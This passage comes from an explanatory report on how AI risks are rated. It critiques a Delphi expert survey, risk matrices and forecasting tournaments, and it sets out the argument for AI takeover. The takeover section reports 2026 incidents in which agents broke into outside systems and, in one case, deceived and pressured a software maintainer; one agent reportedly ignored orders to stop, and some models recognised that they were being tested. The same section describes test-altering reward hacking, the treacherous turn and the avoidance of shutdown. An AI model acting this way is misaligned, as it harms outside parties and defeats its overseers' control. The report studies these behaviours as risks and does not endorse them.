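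0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55.

The next table compares this risk (A) with two others. Risk B is the same except that the 5% chance of catastrophic harm has moved to severe harm. Risk C also has no chance of catastrophe, but substantial harm is more likely. The death counts at each level are invented for illustration, but they fit the scale's definitions.

| Level | Deaths | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
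|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 Minor | 0 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 Severe | 10,000 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 1 million | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average level | | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| Chance of level 3 or higher | | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Expected deaths | | about 51,500 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

Risk A has about 26 times as many expected deaths as risk B, but its score is only 0.05 higher. Like the AIH score for incidents, the average treats all steps between levels as equal, so moving 5% of the probability up one level always adds 0.05.

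The chart plots the average level against the chance of at least substantial harm, so risks A and B would appear at almost the same point. Risk C would look worse than A on both axes, even though it has far fewer expected deaths.

These ratios depend on the invented death tolls. Level 4 covers 100 to 1 million deaths. If a typical severe outcome killed 500,000 people instead of 10,000, risk A would have only a quarter more expected deaths than risk B. If the severe outcome stayed at 10,000 deaths but a typical catastrophe killed 100 million, risk A would have about 2,500 times as many expected deaths as risk B. The average level is the same in all these cases.

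The study's actual results show the same problem. Weapons and cyberattacks score 3.49 and false information scores 3.44, a gap of 0.05, as with risks A and B. But the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe, and false information 12.8%. The scores are close only because the experts gave false information a higher chance of reaching at least one of the lower levels.

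Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would move false information out of the top five. Misalignment, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, would both rank above it. This ranking doesn't assume that the steps between severity levels are equal, but it leaves out every harm below the top level. The best summary is probably the full set of five probabilities for each risk, which MIT FutureTech publishes as a color-coded table.

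### The critique of risk matrices

Safety engineers have faced similar problems for decades with risk matrices, tables that combine severity and likelihood ratings into a priority such as "low" or "high". Cox analyzed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

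*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent. The matrix gives the small spill "medium" priority because its severity is negligible, and gives the larger one "high" priority. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

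Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a hazard "medium" if either value is high and "low" if neither is. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is "medium", and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 is "low", but its risk is 0.135, about twice as large. Cox showed that with a pattern like this, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

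It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the idea with data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The worst infections, such as HIV, were very rare among Canadian blood donors, while milder ones, such as the Epstein-Barr virus, were common. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirms one of Cox's criticisms. However, none of the real infections ended up in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversed rankings only after adding four artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

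AI harms seem to follow the same pattern as the infections, since scams happen daily and nobody has yet seen a takeover. The Delphi study avoids part of the problem because its experts gave probabilities instead of choosing labels such as "likely" or "rare", but its severity levels are still very wide.

Another problem with the *Severity × Likelihood* chart is that both axes depend on likelihood. Shifting probability from minor harm to severe harm moves a risk both right and up, even if the severe harm is no worse. Risks in the upper right corner are therefore not necessarily high on two separate measures.

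### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts' written comments show that some of them did not mean mass death by "catastrophe", although a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 sounds like a forecast of it.

One expert on cyberattacks wrote that such attacks already exceed the catastrophic level, which the expert gave as $20 billion a year. An expert on fraud used the same figure for scams. That rate reaches the scale's $100 billion threshold in five years. These experts were apparently adding up many separate losses, whereas California's law on advanced AI counts only the damage from a single incident.

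A third expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were unemployed for a year, their lost income would reach the catastrophic level. The expert noted that this could happen even while society as a whole flourished.

Because experts were to use the highest level that applied, a risk that kills nobody is still catastrophic if it costs $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The published figures don't show how much of the 21% comes from mass deaths and how much from financial losses, so the 21% can't be read as the chance that AI will kill a million people.

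Besides the mismatched anchors, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to measure. They had adjusted the thresholds after testing the scale on six experts, who thought aloud while completing the survey. They think a better scale would need its own Delphi study, in which experts first agree on what belongs at each level. These are reasonable grounds for using the scale, but the results are still hard to interpret.

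The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, which adds to the uncertainty. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues had considered adding a sixth level but decided it would make the survey more demanding without making it much more precise. Experts who expected a loss of $50 billion therefore had to round up or down. Rounding up raised the reported chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how often experts did so.

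The boundaries between risks were also unclear to some experts. "False information" was supposed to cover only unintentional errors, such as references invented by language models, because deliberate propaganda and scams had their own categories. But in their comments on false information, one expert cited the money lost to scams, and another said that misleading information keeps fascist governments in power. If many experts read the category this broadly, its place in the top five is weak evidence of how they view unintentional errors by AI systems.

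AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, fitted the scale worst because none of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but several said they could not do this properly. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against drawing conclusions from its low ratings. The statement that none of the 24 risks fell below 5% still includes AI welfare.

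### Who answered

People who spend their careers on AI risk may think it more serious than other experts do. Some participants nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues' recommendations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Those who declined may have been less worried about AI or had less time.

Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may be more concerned about AI risks than the wider profession, and that their probabilities may match reality less closely than those of good forecasters. In forecasting tournaments, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a strong record. The researchers chose specialists anyway because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. This is a better reason to trust the experts' ranking of the risks than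 their percentages.

But a different group of experts rated each risk, which weakens the ranking. If cybersecurity specialists are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in discrimination, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the two risks are equally serious. Estimates from the small groups are also less reliable. The 12% chance of an environmental catastrophe with mitigations comes from about 34 people.

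One question did go to all 272 experts. They chose up to three of the 24 risks that they were most concerned about over the next five years:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

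Three of these five also lead the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, since one expert described it as a silent loss of judgment that is very hard to reverse, which the scale doesn't measure.

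The survey format may also have affected the numbers. An expert asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, including "catastrophic", without much thought. This would help explain why even the mildest risks got at least a 5% chance of being catastrophic. One expert noticed that their estimates changed by about 5 points between the two scenarios and wondered how much of that came from a preference for round numbers.

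For these reasons, Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also call 10% a convenient reference level with no special meaning. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The paper makes a similar claim, citing guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail partly from the record of past failures. A limit designed for such estimates can't simply be applied to an average of opinions, especially when some of the experts counted the accumulated cost of scams as a catastrophe.

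### Different ideas of mitigation

The phrase "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" is vague, and experts interpreted it differently. One, commenting on dangerous capabilities, assumed it included controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release. Another, commenting on power centralization, assumed that mitigations would address safety but not competition between companies. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety does not cut corners to save money.

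Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short. A precise figure, such as a share of national income to spend on safety, might have influenced the answers even though few experts would know what that money could buy. The researchers accept that the short description may have led experts to imagine different policies.

The study therefore supports only the broad conclusion that experts expect affordable measures to reduce the danger but not remove it. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is not an estimate of what any particular law would achieve. The survey also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and a government would need to know both before deciding which risk to tackle first.

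### Harm from AI, or harm with AI involved?

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes of harm and not just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks, but may only have become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything.

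Suppose criminals would steal $100 billion through online fraud over five years without AI, and $110 billion with it. Two experts who both expect this could still rate the harm differently. If AI plays some part in every fraud, one might attribute the full $110 billion to AI and rate it as catastrophic, while the other might count only the additional $10 billion and rate it as severe.

One expert raised the same problem during the study, with an example from medicine. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die. The expert asked whether to count all these deaths, or only those the most likely alternative would have prevented. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. The survey question is about harm "from" each risk but doesn't specify a comparison,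 so experts could reasonably have answered either way.

### Why the 18 figures don't add up to one

Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe might seem to make disaster almost certain. Adding 10% eighteen times gives 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how closely the risks are connected. Suppose each has a chance of exactly 10%:

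- If the risks were completely independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.
- If they all described the same possible event, the chance would be 10%.

Many of the 24 risks overlap, so one event can fall under several of them. If a company rushed out an unsafe model to beat a rival, regulators failed to notice, and criminals used the model for a cyberattack that caused $150 billion in damage, the catastrophe could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under the last two headings.

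Competitive dynamics and governance failure overlap with other risks because they are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. A race between companies, for example, would cause deaths only by leading to something else, such as an accident or an attack. One expert similarly called risks from interacting AI systems a catalyst for other risks.

The published figures, taken at face value, imply only that the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 is no lower than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Even this minimum shares the weaknesses of the experts' answers, including their different ideas of what a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate a combined probability. To get one, they would have had to ask the experts directly how likely AI is to cause any catastrophe by 2030.

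## AI takeover: rating an event that has never happened

The Delphi experts' 17% estimate for misalignment includes purely financial catastrophes, so it is not a forecast of takeover. Because there are no past takeovers to count, people who rate this risk are judging how convincing the argument for it is.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a Toronto lecture on November 9, 2026 (quoted at length in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.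 Even if nobody died, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

The severity of an AI takeover is easier to rate than its likelihood, because a takeover belongs at the top of the experts' scale whether or not it kills anyone. Most of the dispute is about how likely a takeover is.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts with developers building AI systems that outperform people at the work that brings power, such as research, programming, planning and persuasion. This could happen quickly, because AI that is good at AI research speeds up the development of its successors. As evidence of the pace, Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

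Next, the systems turn out to have goals that differ from their makers'. A modern model's goals come from training; programmers don't write them by hand. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced high scores. If a programming agent is rewarded when its software passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by fixing the fault or by altering the tests. If the grader doesn't notice the difference, training strengthens both habits. Grey and Segerie call the second kind of behavior specification gaming. They also describe a worse possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough and in use.

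People then give these systems wide access to code, money and company networks, since an agent can do little without it. Competition adds to the pressure to grant this access, because a cautious company may lose customers to a bolder one.

Finally, people fail to correct the system. A system that is switched off or retrained can't finish what it was doing, so a capable planner with almost any goal has a reason to avoid both. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) that Christiano said reinforcement learning could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide their tracks. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) gives Christiano's account of how a government might then fail to regain control. The AI could recruit human allies or play people off against each other, and citizens might not know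 whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power.

The argument that AI could take over requires only a competent system that treats human interference as an obstacle. The system doesn't have to become conscious or hate people, as machines do in films. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

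### The agent incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 resembled parts of this argument on a small scale. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it.

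Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

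A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did involve deception. In July, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance alone can't explain what it did.

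Other cases did not involve hacking. In July, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Atherton lists a February case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails even though she told it to stop.

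A scale of actual harm puts nearly all of these events at or near the bottom, but a scale designed for early warning rates them differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines five warning levels based on what investigators have observed, regardless of the damage. At Level 0 there are no signs of lost control, and at Level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places a set of recent incidents at Level 2, citing behavior such as deception and acquiring resources without authorization.

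### From small failures to large ones

We can learn about a disaster from a near miss if the same fault could cause both. The fault in these incidents was that agents kept pursuing a task even when it required them to break into someone else's system or deceive a stranger. The damage was small, but a more capable agent with the same fault could do more.

But in one respect the incidents make the danger look greater than it is. Most happened in tests where the models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses, and the British test ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the rate of attacks in such tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. The agents were also trying to get a test result, and there is no sign that they had plans for afterwards.

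Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that the "rogue" behavior became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is a fair point, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be on anyone's list of incidents.

Better behavior in later tests is also hard to interpret. When the British institute reran its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their output more often described the scenario as a test. The models may have become safer or better at recognizing tests. Christiano warned in Toronto that behavior during an evaluation may not show how a system will act once it is in use.

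The table separates what people have observed from what the takeover argument adds.

| Step | Observed by late 2026 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | AI solves open mathematical problems and breaks into real computer systems | AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including action in the physical world |
| Different goals | Agents break rules to finish a task or learn how they are graded | A lasting goal that a system pursues across many tasks and hides from its developers |
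| Wide access | Agents in tests reached the internet and other organizations' systems | Control of enough money, infrastructure or weapons to defy a government |
| Failed correction | One agent reportedly ignored commands to stop, and models sometimes recognize tests | Resistance that no company or state can overcome |

Specialists find the evidence for the second row hardest to interpret. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Its author would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection and what an average human would want, but would probably pick Claude. The essay predates the incidents of 2026, and its author remains very worried about future models.

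### The case that the risk is high and near

Hinton said in Toronto that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He sees few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compares the task to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

Christiano thinks the risk is urgent because AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, leaving little time to notice a problem and agree on a response. Slowing down at that point would be painful, because companies fear their rivals and governments fear other governments. Weak security makes this worse, because if a company halted a dangerous project, an adversary could steal the work and continue. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both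 OpenAI and Anthropic. For these reasons, he wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down later. He admits that few people share his view on stopping now.

He gave several figures within about a week, some in the lectures and others on a podcast (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the figure in the last row.

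| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers down much | "significantly more than" 10% |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | Developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
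| Misalignment ends normal life for "you", through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None stated | "maybe 20 percent" |

The takeover figures are roughly consistent. A 50% chance over three years would be about 21% a year if the risk were constant, and Christiano says much of it lies beyond the first year. The 20% in the last row covers more than takeover, since collateral damage could kill someone even if humans kept control. All of these are rough guesses, and their qualifications are easily lost when people repeat them. Constantin's headline changes "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to "about 10%", and Wilkins applies the coin flip to "the next year or so" instead of three years.

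The argument also depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to lead to a takeover. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, a risk above 10% at full speed implies that superintelligence would lead to a takeover that same year in more than 30% of cases (10 ÷ 33). A critic could accept Christiano's whole timeline and still reject that figure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers train AI systems without designing their goals, so those goals may have little in common with what the developers intended. Evolution similarly shaped human taste to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the matter and energy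 that people need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it, so methods that work on weaker systems have to work on a stronger one at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban.

The comparison with evolution is probably too weak to support their conclusion. Developers can test a model and deliberately correct it by retraining, which evolution could not do. If capabilities grow slowly, each generation of models also gives developers some warning about the next. Their point that there is only one attempt is strongest if capabilities jump, which Christiano also fears. He is less certain of failure than they are, but thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. Patel says the hope is that AI systems will help solve the problem as they improve.

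### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but over decades, because laboratory results have to become products and organizations then have to learn to use them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it.

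The strength of this view is its challenge to the assumption that intelligence brings power. A system in a data center can produce brilliant plans and still lack permission to act on them. Banks limit payments, companies restrict access, and armies require authorization. These controls don't depend on the system having good goals, so they are useful when nobody can verify its goals. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by increasing inequality. They did not try to put probabilities on their predictions.

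In their September essay, the two revised part of this position in response to the events of 2026. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures, and argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think additional money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, but accept that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies invest enough.

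The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. It also objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The incidents provide some evidence for both sides. Better security would have stopped the agents, but well-funded companies that knew about the danger had not put it in place.

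### The case that takeover is a distraction

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender reject the discussion of AI takeover in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms with identifiable victims, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that companies benefit when regulators focus on an imaginary apocalypse, because the story makes their products sound powerful and commits them to very little. They want policy based on research into observable harms.

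In early 2024, they compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that the models could reason, which is hard to maintain now that AI proves theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Their political argument doesn't depend on that claim. Regulators have limited time, and wrongly arrested people need help whatever happens later.

More recent critics focus on assumptions and vocabulary. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind claims of existential risk and recommends less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how societies build AI into their institutions. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that terms such as "super intelligence" misdirect public concern, a claim that experiments can test.

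The distraction argument is about how to divide attention. It can't show that takeover is unlikely, because a company may profit from a warning even if it is true. The remedies for present harms and for takeover also don't always compete. A rule that makes companies liable for their AI agents would help a small business that an agent had hacked, and it would encourage companies to control their agents in ways that might prevent something worse.

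### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential catastrophe are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which is a sudden, overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken a society's institutions over many years until a shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

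Her example combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, and it doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own. In it, deepfakes have made people distrust official messages, automation has left many of them poor, and hospitals and banks all depend on a few AI systems. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity. People ignore emergency instructions, the banks fail, and the government falls. In a healthier society, people would have followed the instructions and the government would have restored order.

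Scales that score one incident at a time would miss this process, and so would a forecast of takeover. The harms on Hanna and Bender's list also matter in this scenario because they could be early stages of something larger.

The evidence for the final stage is thin, though. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and collapses of public trust, and nobody knows at what point a collapse would become irreversible. A slow process also gives people many chances to intervene, if they notice it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control describes the most dangerous scenario as a loss too gradual to notice. *Engineering a Safer World* similarly treats loss of control more as an unfolding process than as a single moment. On that view, the two types can merge, because people might hand over authority gradually and discover only at the end that they can't take it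 back.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

To get estimates from more than a few prominent people, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The table gives median estimates from the superforecasters and the AI experts.

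| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Neither row describes a takeover, because a takeover could leave most people alive. These estimates therefore cover different events from Christiano's 10%, and over different periods. The forecasts were also made before ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament ended.

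Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer, so the institute organized a smaller project in 2023 to find out why. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to investigate their dispute together. Eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. At first, the median was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics, a 250-fold difference. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

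Even a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be a very large risk, equivalent to about 8 million expected deaths. The two camps might therefore both rank AI catastrophe near the top of a list of this century's risks but strongly disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it.

### Why the disagreement persisted

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after AI surpassed people at most intellectual tasks. They largely agreed about capabilities, and both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would reach that point by 2100. Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute, since participants could describe the other side's arguments.

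Moderate disagreements about individual steps can multiply into a very large disagreement about the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides give the first step of the takeover argument a 90% probability. If one side then gives each of the other three steps 65%, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, its total is 0.9 × 0.65³, or about 25%. If the other side gives each of them 10%, its total is 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 0.1%. The two sides differ by a factor of 6.5 on each of those three steps, so their totals differ by a factor of about 275.

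The participants had little evidence to settle those later steps. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The agent incidents of 2026 are relevant to part of that question, but it is much easier for an AI to escape a test than to survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

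People can also agree on what new evidence means and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both sides decide that an incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who started with a 25% probability of catastrophe has odds of 1 to 3, which become 10 to 3, or 77%. Someone who started at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting estimates.

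The two groups' starting points reflected different views of how the world works. The skeptics thought that large changes usually come slowly and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The concerned group thought that past trends are a poor guide to what happens when something more intelligent than humans arrives. Their forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe decline in human welfare and the concerned group giving 40%. CSET notes that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, which is one reason to be careful with any single probability.

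### Who has been right about AI so far

One way to choose between the groups is to check their other forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions, often about politics, that have clear answers within months or a few years. They have done badly on AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a median 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

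*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

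Todd includes his own errors. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. But he chose which forecasts to score, and many concern benchmarks, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far, which fits the view of Kapoor and Narayanan that new capabilities take a long time to change society.

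The record is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on how soon AI will become very capable, but a much weaker reason to give them less weight on takeover. The skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI by 2100, so faster progress mainly brings the date forward. That leaves less time to improve control, but how well a system will do on a mathematics test is a different question from whether it would have dangerous goals and whether people could stop it.

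AI systems are now an alternative to human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds. Takeover is especially hard to forecast because forecasters learn from feedback, and this question provides almost none. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that will do little to show whether a forecast of 10% or 0.1% was better, since both made it the most likely outcome.

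## Public severity scales for asteroids and nuclear accidents

Nobody alive has seen an asteroid devastate a region, so rating that danger poses some of the same problems as rating an AI takeover. But astronomers have had a public scale for it since 1999, and nuclear regulators have had one for accidents since 1990. Both scales are meant mainly to show the public how worried to be, whereas most AI scales are for researchers and regulators.

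### How the Torino scale combines chance and damage

The Torino scale rates a predicted close approach by an asteroid or comet with a whole number from 0 to 10. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it at a meeting in Torino, Italy, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. The number depends on the chance of a collision and the energy it would release, which astronomers estimate from the object's size and speed. The table arranges the upper levels by NASA's published descriptions.

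| Chance of collision | Local destruction | Regional devastation | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (above 99%) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Serious but uncertain threat | No separate level | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| 1% or more | 3 | 4 | No separate level |

Levels 0 to 2 cover smaller chances. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), an asteroid less than 20 m across stays at 0 even if it is sure to hit. A larger one is at 0 only if its chance of hitting is low enough, and that limit is lower for bigger asteroids. The 20 m cutoff is not entirely reassuring, because the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about that size and injured more than 1,500 people.

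The levels are also uneven. The scale has no level between 3 and 8 for an asteroid that could cause only local destruction, so a 2% chance of impact and a 90% chance both get a 3.

A higher level doesn't always mean greater expected harm either. An asteroid that is certain to hit and would kill 10,000 people is at level 8. One that has a 5% chance of hitting and would kill 1 billion is at level 6 or 7, although its expected death toll is 50 million. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), the paper that set out the system, acknowledges that there is no perfect way to turn several dimensions into one number. It recommends always giving the date of the encounter with the level, because the level doesn't show how much time is left.

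### Why the wording changed

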